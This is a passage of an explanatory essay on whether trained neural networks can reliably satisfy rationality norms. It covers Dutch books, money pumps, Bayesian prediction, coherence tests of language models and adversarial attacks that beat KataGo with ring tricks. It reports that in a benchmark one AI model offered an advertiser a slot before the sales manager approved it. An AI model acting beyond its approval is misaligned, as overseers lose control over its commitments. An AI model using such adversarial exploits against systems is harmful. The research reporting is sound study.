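# Can trained neural networks be reliably rational?

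## What would it take for a system to be reliably rational?

Philosophers, economists and statisticians describe rationality using norms, which are rules that a rational agent's beliefs or choices must satisfy. For example, degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Beliefs or preferences that jointly satisfy such a norm are called coherent. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The networks behind current language models often come close to satisfying these norms, which is a weaker achievement than satisfying them every time.

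*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven language models short sets of records and asked related questions about each set in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. One set described 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had chosen a slow or a fast charger for each battery, and had put most of the older line's batteries on the slow one. The models were asked how likely a randomly drawn battery would be to keep more than 80% of its capacity if it were put on the slow charger regardless of its line. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735. In other conversations it gave the figures needed to calculate the answer: each line's share of the stock, and the rate at which each line's slow-charged batteries kept their capacity. All of these were right, and they combine to 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605, the correct answer. The figure 0.6735 is the rate among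 the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, so the model had overlooked how many of those came from the older line. On most of the test's items, its direct answer almost exactly matched the one calculated from its other answers.

Whether training can make a network reliably satisfy such norms depends on the norm and on what "reliably" means. So does whether training is good enough if it can only make violations rare.

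### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, people or automatic checkers score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once the model is in use, the weights normally stay fixed, so new information reaches it only as text in the conversation. Two separate conversations usually have nothing in common except the weights.

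This recipe doesn't compare a model's answers to different questions unless a developer adds that comparison. DeepSeek's battery answers all came from the same function, each from a separate input, so they agree only where training happened to shape the function that way. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) make a related point in *(Ir)rationality in AI* about language models that seem irrational. People are judging these models by measures other than their training goals, and the models are not failing at those goals.

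### The norms

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. By the probability axioms, no credence lies outside that range, a logical truth has credence 1, and the credence in "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true, is the sum of the credences in A and in B. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain. The two should sum to 1 and they sum to 1.2. At these credences $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.60 is also a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. An agent that buys both has spent $1.20 and will collect exactly $1. This is a Dutch book: a set of bets, priced by the agent's own credences, on which the agent loses whatever happens. (With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, the bettor would buy both tickets from the agent.)

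The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the theorem in both directions. Credences that break the axioms always allow a Dutch book, and credences that obey them never do, given some restrictions on the bets. The trouble with incoherence, in the encyclopedia's words, "cannot be that it will lead to losses", because an agent can refuse to bet or never meet a clever bettor, and a bettor who took the wrong side of every ticket would give the agent a sure gain. Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency: the agent values the pair of tickets at $1.20 although the pair is worth $1 in every possible case. The size of the best Dutch book is still a useful measure. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calls it the arbitrage profit, the largest sure gain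 per unit staked, which here is ten cents on the dollar.

The axioms cover credences at a single time, and Bayes' rule covers how they should change. An agent that learns some evidence E should multiply its credence in a hypothesis H by the probability of E given H, and divide by the overall probability of E. The numbers in the following example come from one of Potash's items. Of all news sources, 65% are careful and get 85% of their reports right, and the rest are careless and get 55% right. A fact-checker confirms one report from a source of unknown kind. The chance of a correct report was 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.745, so the credence that the source is careful should rise from 0.65 to 0.65 × 0.85 / 0.745, or about 0.74. There is a betting argument for this rule too, with the bets spread over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes two wagers and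 a later third that together cost an agent who violates the rule two cents, whatever happens.

The basic norm for preferences is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So they prefer one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one. If they start with A, they will swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a little to swap B for A. They end up with the cup they started with and less money, which makes them a money pump.

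A drinker who foresees the whole scheme will stop after the first swap and keep C without paying. Gustafsson replies by moving the payment to the front. The drinker holds A and is first offered the chance to pay a small fee to keep A and receive no more offers. If they decline, they can swap A for B and stop. If they decline that too, they can swap A for C. The drinker reasons backwards. At the last step they would take C over A, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and they prefer B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A minus the fee, and they prefer A even at that price. They pay for a cup they could have kept free by refusing all three offers. Foresight doesn't prevent this loss, because it comes from the circle in their preferences.

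The most ambitious norm is to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They find Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, so this person should give up Bangkok for an 80% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam), but not for a 70% chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022)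 calls this the prevailing theory but lists four serious challenges to it, from infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A departure from expected utility is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than a pair of credences that sums to 1.2.

### Coherence, accuracy and good goals

None of these norms guarantees truth. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd but coherent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Coherence is a relation among the forecaster's own answers, so it doesn't depend on what happens in the world, as accuracy does. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model's probabilities can match observed frequencies on many events and still be incoherent, or be coherent and fail to match those frequencies.

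A model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have bad goals. Such a model acts on definite beliefs and a definite utility function, but in Andrews's words "both could be terrible". Decision theory in this form is a minimal account of rationality that does not specify which desires are appropriate.

Incoherence is, however, evidence of inaccuracy. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. If it gives the team less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, we can know before the tournament starts that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but not which one. Such tests can also establish only so much about a network's inner workings, because they apply to its stated answers. Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether those answers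 correspond to anything that deserves to be called belief.

### What "reliably" can mean

People who call a system reliable may mean that it performs well on average, that it behaves the same way across repeats and rewordings, or that it never fails in a case that matters. One system can score very differently on these. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a day's work in a simulated organisation, with 100 tasks and three runs of each. The best model, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, succeeded on 68.2% of runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% in all three runs. In one task it played a television programming director, and in two of the three runs it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it.

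The model solved half the tasks in all three runs, failed 16% in all three, and had mixed results on the remaining third or so. If each run of each task had an independent 68.2% chance of success, it would have solved only about 32% of tasks all three times. The real figure is higher because the chance of success differs between tasks. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so the scores should not be taken to represent office work in general. The gap between the model's 68.2% average success rate and the 50% of tasks it solved every time is more informative.

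Good average performance does not guarantee consistency, which means behaving the same way across repeated runs and across wordings with the same meaning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) counts consistency as one dimension of reliability, and under its definition an agent that fails a task every time has consistent outcomes. Consistency is also separate from coherence. Potash tested some items in three wordings. GLM 5.3's contradictions mostly appeared under some wordings but not others, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash had contradictions that persisted across all three wordings, which asking again would not fix.

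A system is reliable in the strict sense if it behaves as required in every case that matters. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine much stronger than any human player, falls short of this standard despite its high average performance. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win, and compared the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%, or roughly 40 positions. In the examples they print, a rotation or reflection shifts the winning chances by up to 69%. The engine ran without randomness, so it would have repeated these contradictions every time it evaluated the same boards. The percentages hold only for positions drawn at random. When the researchers used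 a genetic algorithm to search for inconsistencies, they found up to nine times as many. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system never contradicts itself, but for most properties it is very hard to prove that no counterexample exists.

These tests are valid only if the two inputs pose the same question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests language models on chess positions and their left-right mirror images, but it has to drop castling rights from the mirrored board, so some pairs match only within a chess engine's margin of error. The problem is worse for preferences, because if "coffee that I could have had free" counts as a different outcome from "coffee", no series of choices is inconsistent. Gustafsson avoids this by counting two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them.

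Which demand matters depends on the claim. Someone who acts on hundreds of a model's forecasts, none of them ruinous alone, needs a good average. A court or an employer that has to treat like cases alike also needs consistency, however high the average. The claim that nobody can exploit a system holds only if no violation is within anyone's reach. The same is true of a safety argument that predicts what an agent will do from the premise that its preferences are coherent. A success rate of 99.9% does not establish that premise, because the argument may depend on the remaining cases. Most experiments on current models measure averages, and some measure consistency.

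### Bounded rationality

Perhaps nothing could meet the strict demand. Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. Simon's agents satisfice: they take the first option that is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Human beings cannot check all their beliefs for consistency, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking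 Rationality*, add that there is a lack of evidence that the incoherence people actually show leaves them worse off. They also distinguish theories that equate rationality with consistency from theories that equate it with achieving one's goals.

On this view perfect rationality was never attainable, so it is no surprise that a network falls short of it. That seems right, but the norms can still be useful. Peano's axioms remain the standard for arithmetic, although nobody would teach children from them. Limited resources also excuse some failures much better than others. No one can fault a system for being unsure about the trillionth digit of π. DeepSeek's battery answer is harder to excuse, since the model could supply all four numbers correctly and combining them takes two multiplications and an addition. It was not short of computation either, since it used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning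 per answer on average, more than any other model in Potash's test. The remaining question is how far short of the norms a given system falls, and on which questions.

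## Why does training make a network only approximately rational?

Developers train a language model to predict text accurately rather than programming Bayes' rule into it. The most accurate predictions it could make are the ones that Bayes' rule gives, and actual networks come close to these without reaching them. Training controls a network's average error, so the network can still make large errors on rare inputs. The usual objective does not compare a model's answers to different questions, so contradictions between them can go uncorrected. People also use networks in situations that the training data did not cover.

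### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Developers usually train a predictor to minimise its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A forecast that comes true has a loss of 0.15 bits if its probability was 90%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

Imagine a mint that makes bent coins. Each coin has a fixed probability θ of landing heads, and all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally common. A network receives the first few tosses of a coin and outputs a probability q that the next toss will be heads. Training repeats this with a fresh coin each time. Now take all the training sequences that begin with the same history, such as heads, heads, tails, heads, and let p be the share of them that continue with heads. The network's average loss on that history is

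−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. So the network does best when it outputs the share p for every history.

A coin with bias θ produces a particular sequence of h heads in n tosses with probability θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. Averaged over all the mint's coins, this comes to h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!. For the same sequence followed by one more head, the average is (h + 1)!(n − h)!/(n + 2)!. The ratio of the two is the share that continues with heads:

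p = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

After three heads and one tail, the best forecast is 4/6, or about 0.67.

This is also the Bayesian answer. Coins that favour heads produce histories full of heads more often than other coins do, so they account for more of the training sequences with such a history. Each coin's share of those sequences is its posterior probability, or its probability given the observed tosses. The best forecast, called the posterior predictive, is the average of θ over all the coins, weighted by these probabilities.

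*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proved the result for any countable set of hypotheses and any prior over them. The network never has to represent θ or calculate an average over coins, because randomly sampling the training data does the averaging during training. After training, the network can respond to new evidence without changing its weights. Something similar holds for text. Each document comes from a writer with particular knowledge, opinions and habits, and a model that infers these from the words so far will predict the next word better.

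The proof describes the best possible predictor. A real network matches it only if some setting of its weights computes the right function and the training algorithm finds that setting.

### How close trained networks come

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the coin problem, using sequences of ten tosses. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The ideal predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails have occurred, so heads then tails should leave it in the same state as tails then heads. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states, they found a grid much like the one this theory predicts.

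A year later, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with optimal agents more thoroughly, on 14 tasks with known exact solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying both against using the one that looks better. Over ten training runs per task, the networks' behaviour became "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agent's.

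The trained network's inner workings matched the Bayesian agent's less well. Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate between the two agents' memory states. The Bayesian agent could simulate the trained network accurately, but the trained network could not always simulate the Bayesian agent. The researchers suspect that trained networks store unnecessary detail. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state, but they may put the trained network in two different states.

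*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports similar tests on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In one task, a secret code matched each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 outputs. About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes are possible, too many to memorise. After seeing some pairs, an ideal predictor gives equal probability to every unused output and zero probability to the used ones. The transformer's uncertainty differed from the exact value by only 0.003 bits on average. It could not have matched the ideal exactly, because the last step of a transformer's calculation makes every probability positive.

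In another task, a random process moved between five hidden states and emitted a symbol at each step. A transformer tuned for this task had an average error of 0.000075 bits. A second transformer of about the same size, used to compare types of network, had an error of 0.049 bits, roughly 650 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues call the result exact Bayesian inference, but these figures suggest that how close a network comes depends heavily on how its developers set it up. The type of network matters too. A recurrent network did about as well as the transformer on the secret codes but had an error of 0.41 bits on the hidden states. It recalled which of 16 targets went with a given cue only 0.5% of the time, while the transformer was always right.

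Ordinary language models also come close to Bayesian prediction on simple problems. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 outcomes of a coin-like process and compared their next predictions with a Bayesian's. After the researchers mixed a 1% share of a 50/50 guess into the models' forecasts, the model with 7 billion weights lost 0.020 bits more per prediction than the Bayesian, and the model with 14 billion lost 0.011 bits more. When the models had seen few outcomes, their forecasts were clearly closer to the Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies of the outcomes so far.

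A network can also behave like a Bayesian with an unhelpful prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models transformers' outputs as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. One memorises, treating the tasks in the training data as the only possible ones, and the other generalises to the whole distribution those tasks came from. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is. This average predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

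Suppose a network is trained on only two coins, with biases of 0.3 and 0.8, and then tested on a fair coin that lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. A predictor that has memorised the two coins will favour the 0.3 coin by about 800,000 to 1 and put the chance of heads at 0.3. One that allows for every possible bias will put it at 0.5. Both predictors are coherent and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but only the second has a prior that includes the fair coin.

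### Average error and the error on each input

Suppose a network gives exactly the right probability on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and is wrong by 0.5 on the other. Its mean squared error is 0.5²/1000, or 0.00025. A network that is wrong by about 0.016 on every input has the same mean squared error. Errors of 0.016 are harmless for most purposes, but an error of 0.5 makes the first network useless on that input.

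Log loss has the same weakness. If the right answer on the bad input is certain and the network gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit higher on that input but only a thousandth of a bit higher on average. Log loss heavily penalizes extreme overconfidence, since the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches zero, but it penalizes a moderate error on an unusual input much less. The algorithm adjusts the weights using the examples it samples, so a rare kind of input has little influence on them.

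A small error rate also becomes noticeable with use. If each question independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a bad input, someone who asks a thousand questions has a 63% chance of hitting at least one. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested whether language models meet a requirement of Bayesian forecasting, that the current forecast equal the average of the forecasts expected after the next observation. After one head, for instance, the coin forecast is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the average weighted by probability is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Nothing in a transformer's design enforces this equality, so a language model can satisfy it only approximately. The study used short sequences and looked for stark violations, because a model with any fixed chance of error would almost certainly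 fail on a long enough sequence.

A network's average accuracy can hide larger errors on some orderings of the evidence. Tosses of a single coin carry the same information in any order, but language models often change their predictions when the order changes. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses, using several standard ways of marking each toss's position in the sequence. Averaged over orderings, the transformers' forecasts lost only 0.0017 to 0.0022 bits per toss compared with a Bayesian reference. On the worst ordering the researchers sampled, the loss was 0.0049 to 0.0098 bits. These losses are tiny, but the true worst case could be larger because the researchers tested only a sample of orderings.

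A transformer without position markers gave the same forecast for every ordering, up to rounding error. Language models generally can't do without these markers, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. When Chlon and colleagues reset the position markers inside a trained Qwen model, the effect of order on its coin predictions fell by a factor of about 21, but the predictions became slightly worse. On a control task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 (in natural-logarithm units).

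Chlon and colleagues conclude that order effects show these models are not exact Bayesians, though the models could still predict nearly as well as one. They also prove that if a model's average loss is close to the Bayesian's, its predictions cannot differ greatly between orderings on average. That is reassuring for someone who needs good predictions overall, but the theorem does not limit the difference between any two particular orderings. A loan applicant, for example, could not conclude from it that the order of the documents in their file made no difference.

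### An objective that does not reward coherence

More data and larger networks might reduce errors on rare inputs. But *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a kind of incoherence that would remain even in a perfect text predictor.

Suppose that half the texts about a painting come from an author who always says it is a forgery, and half from an author who always says it is genuine. Each author is consistent, but the first writes formally 70% of the time and the second only 30%, and both write informally otherwise. Dragonevskiy measures the link between style and author with a number ρ, where the first author writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so here ρ is 0.4.

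A perfect predictor that has read a formal opening should use Bayes' rule to infer who is writing. The probability that it is the first author is 0.5 × 0.7/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. So the predictor gives the claim "this painting is a forgery" a credence of 0.7 in formal text and, by the same reasoning, 0.3 in informal text. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the painting is a forgery. A trader can sell the predictor a ticket for 70 cents in a formal conversation and buy an identical one from it for 30 cents in an informal conversation. The payouts cancel whether or not the painting is a forgery, and the trader keeps 40 cents. In general, selling one ticket and buying one yields a sure gain of ρ, the difference between the two credences. The arbitrage profit per unit staked is half of that, or 0.2 here.

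The predictor's credences are coherent within each style, since 0.7 for "forgery" goes with 0.3 for "genuine". They contradict each other only across the two styles, and log loss doesn't penalize that contradiction. A model that gave a credence of 0.5 in both styles would be coherent, but log loss would penalize it more, at 1 bit per assertion compared with 0.88 for the incoherent model. More data and a larger network would bring the model closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

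One objection is that the predictor is not being irrational, because style in these texts is evidence about the author and a rational agent uses its evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the situation changes when people ask the model questions. A user's choice between formal and informal language is not evidence about the painting. If the people who deploy a model promise that it will treat both wordings as the same question, it should answer them alike, but training on text alone gives it no information about that promise. Dragonevskiy uses "defect" to mean this mismatch between imitating text and answering questions, not a mistake in applying Bayes' rule.

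The reply seems right for a model that people consult about paintings, but it would not apply to one that people use only to predict what an author will write next. The theorem also covers only one stage of training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add other objectives, and rewarding the correct answer in both styles would push the two credences together. That works best for questions with known answers. If nobody knows whether the painting is a forgery, developers have to reward agreement between the answers directly, and Dragonevskiy proposes training the model against a betting adversary to do this.

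Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and found that their credences were close to coherent within a single question format. But a bettor could make a sure profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting across formats, or on both a claim and its negation. The theorem can explain only the differences between formats. Dragonevskiy attributes the contradictions over negation to limits in how models represent negation.

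### When use differs from training

The Bayesian derivation assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. To test what happens when they do not, Agarwal and colleagues trained their hidden-state transformer on sequences of 20 steps and then gave it longer ones. Its average error rose from 0.000075 bits at 20 steps to 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50, which is still small but almost 400 times the original. They also trained a version without attention (the mechanism that combines information from different positions) in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but reached 1.79 bits at 50. Both networks were accurate at the training length, so testing only at that length would not have revealed that the second fails almost completely on longer sequences.

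*Universal priors* (2026) reports a more systematic failure in transformers that estimate many related quantities at once. On data like their training data, they stayed "remarkably close" to the exact Bayesian estimator. On inputs of lengths not seen in training, they behaved like a Bayesian who gives the evidence the wrong weight, raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power other than 1.

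Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to measure such failures in agents that learn from rewards. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the agent's current situation, where value means the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The loss of any other action is the difference between its value and the highest value. The rational risk gap is the difference between the expected total loss over a task in deployment and the average total loss over the training episodes.

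The gap has two parts. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training environment and the one where people use the agent. The intrinsic part arises even without such differences, because the agent learned from a limited number of episodes. For a task of H steps, Qian and colleagues prove that the extrinsic part is at most

L·H·W(start) + L·(K + 1)·H²·W(dynamics).

W(start) measures how much the starting situations differ between the two environments, and W(dynamics) measures how much the effects of actions differ. L and K are constants that describe how sharply values and situations can change. Doubling the length of a task doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The second term quadruples because altered dynamics push the agent a little further off course at each step, and every step off course can lose reward.

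The bound on the intrinsic part also contains a term proportional to H² divided by the square root of the number of training episodes. To keep this term constant while doubling H, the length of the task, developers would need about 16 times as many episodes. Another term does not shrink with more training. The bound is an upper limit, so an agent's actual gap may grow much more slowly. It also rests on assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves.

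Qian and colleagues tested the theory on two simple games. In Taxi, the agent drives a passenger to a destination on a grid, and in Cliff Walking it crosses a grid without stepping off an edge. The game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one during training, but not in the final test. The more often this happened, the larger the gap. With 10% random actions, the average gap over five runs was 35.3 in Taxi and 206.7 in Cliff Walking. Adding a penalty on large weights, a standard guard against overfitting, reduced these gaps to 15.1 and 150.1 at the best setting. Some other settings made almost no difference in Cliff Walking, and the results in Taxi varied a lot between runs. The experiments support the direction of the predicted effects, but they do not test how the gap grows with the length of the task.

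Qian and colleagues use "rational" in an unusual sense. Their measure shows how much value an agent loses, and a large loss may come from incoherent choices or simply from missing information. A driver who takes the best route on the map, unaware that a tree has just fallen across it, acts rationally by the standards of decision theory but suffers a loss on this measure. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and chose an objective standard because a trained network's beliefs are hard to inspect, whereas anyone can observe its behaviour.

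### Irrationality or ignorance in language models?

The same problem affects a follow-up on language models. Qian and He (2026) argue in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* that a model can have the right values after training and still fail to act on them. They define rational value risk as the difference between an ideal reasoner's expected score and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most models, they sampled 64 answers to each question.

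Qwen2.5-72B had a rational value risk of 0.042 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 0.270 on programming tasks, and 0.885 on recent competition problems from MathArena. The stronger models in the study had lower risks on MathArena: 0.414 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.431 for GPT-5.5 and 0.510 for GPT-5.2. Qian and He also followed Tülu-3-8B through three stages of training, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and then on tasks with checkable answers. Its risk on GSM8K fell from 0.412 to 0.142 and then to 0.139, but its risk on MathArena stayed at about 0.99.

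On all these tasks, Qian and He set the ideal reasoner's score to 1, since every question has a correct answer. The model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its rational value risk is its error rate. Qwen2.5-72B's risk of 0.885 means that it got 11.5% of answers right. Competition problems are hard, and failing to solve one does not make a person irrational. The measure cannot distinguish a model that lacks the necessary mathematics from one that has it and fails to use it, and the title depends on that distinction.

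Open-ended conversation has no correct answer, so Qian and He used a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in for the ideal reasoner. With another model as judge, the risk on one set of conversations was 0.208 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.122 for Qwen2.5-72B. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers on a different set, its risk was −0.002, meaning it rated them slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. These numbers depend on the judge and the stand-in as well as on the model being tested.

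Qian and He's results on voting are better evidence of something like irrationality. They sampled several answers to each problem and kept the most common one. On a set of harder mathematics problems called MATH, going from 2 votes to 32 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 0.451 to 0.212. So on many of these problems, the model gave the correct answer more often than any other, but a single attempt would still often have missed it. Ignorance alone doesn't explain those errors. Dividing a model's mistakes into random variation and consistent bias would separate ignorance from irrationality more cleanly than rational value risk does.

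### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go has neither of these complications. Its rules define winning exactly, and the best programs are far stronger than any human player. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Each version trained to beat an equally strong opponent, so one might expect it to have found and fixed its own weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first tricked KataGo into passing too early when it played without looking ahead. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power that KataGo had used. The researchers then patched this weakness and trained a new opponent, which learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture it. This kind of attack won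 more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

The attacking programs are so bad at Go that most human amateurs can beat them. They beat KataGo only by steering the game into positions it misjudges. Human experts have learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's average performance was extraordinary, but that average came from games between strong, similar players, and the attackers didn't have to play like them.

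In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. The resulting program beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker with a larger ring won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a different trick, which made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The second defence was nine rounds in which the defender and attacker took turns training against each other. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer,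 but ring attacks beat that too.

To a human, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples rather than the general idea. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that only plays equally strong opponents may never explore the positions that expose a flawed judgement. The defences helped somewhat, since new attacks became less effective when the defender searched more deeply. But they did not eliminate the mistake, even though the developers knew exactly which mistake to prevent.

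### Do language models only imitate rationality?

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, explains such failures in language models differently. The first stage of training teaches a model to reproduce human text. On this view, nothing in that training directly promotes accurate beliefs or success in reaching goals. A model that learns chess from written games, for instance, gets the same reward whether the player it copies wins or loses. The model reasons well when it imitates people who reason well, so its rationality is "incidental" and brittle, because it may start to imitate something else at any moment. The post's main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which responded to some users with apparent anger in early 2023. A highly capable system might adopt a bad goal in this way and then pursue it intelligently.

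One commenter objected that the argument applies only to models trained purely on text, and that systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning pose a greater danger. Another argued that rationality consists of good methods for solving problems, and that the first stage of training builds most of those methods. People often publish a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, this commenter said, so a model that learns to predict such conclusions has to work them out somehow, and its method need not copy any human's. As evidence, the commenter pointed to GPT-4's ability to solve complicated problems without writing out the steps. The post's author replied that failures may well become rarer as models improve, but that nobody can guarantee they will reach zero before the models become very powerful. A third commenter was not surprised by any of this, saying that no computer can be perfectly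 rational.

The Bayesian result counts against the strongest version of the argument. Log loss rewards a model for drawing correct conclusions from evidence, because that improves its predictions. But it rewards accuracy about text, which Dragonevskiy's two authors show can differ from having a single coherent view of the world. The post is also partly out of date. Its author noted that later stages of training might change its conclusions, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks, which rewards a model for reaching a goal.

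The claim that networks are brittle is harder to dismiss, but imitation is probably not the main cause of the brittleness. KataGo was trained to win by playing against itself, not by copying human games, and it still lost to opponents that most amateurs could beat.

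## How coherent are the probabilities that language models state?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of three election candidates a 40% chance of winning. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, since they sum to 80%, but all three sum to 120%, so checking the forecasts only in pairs would miss the contradiction. In 1937 de Finetti published a theorem that covers every possible contradiction in a set of forecasts, and economists have recently used it to test language models.

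### De Finetti's theorem and the best Dutch book

Take a finite list of events, and divide the possible futures into outcomes, each of which settles whether every event on the list happens. In the election there are four outcomes: one for each candidate, and one in which somebody else wins. De Finetti proved that two statements are equivalent:

- Some assignment of probabilities to the outcomes yields every probability the forecaster stated.
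- No set of bets at the stated probabilities gives a bettor a sure gain.

Andrews points out that, because of this equivalence, a model that passes the test cannot fail any other test of probabilistic coherence on the same answers.

A bettor can find the best Dutch book with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, with a negative number for a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it does not. In outcome j the bettor gains

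Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

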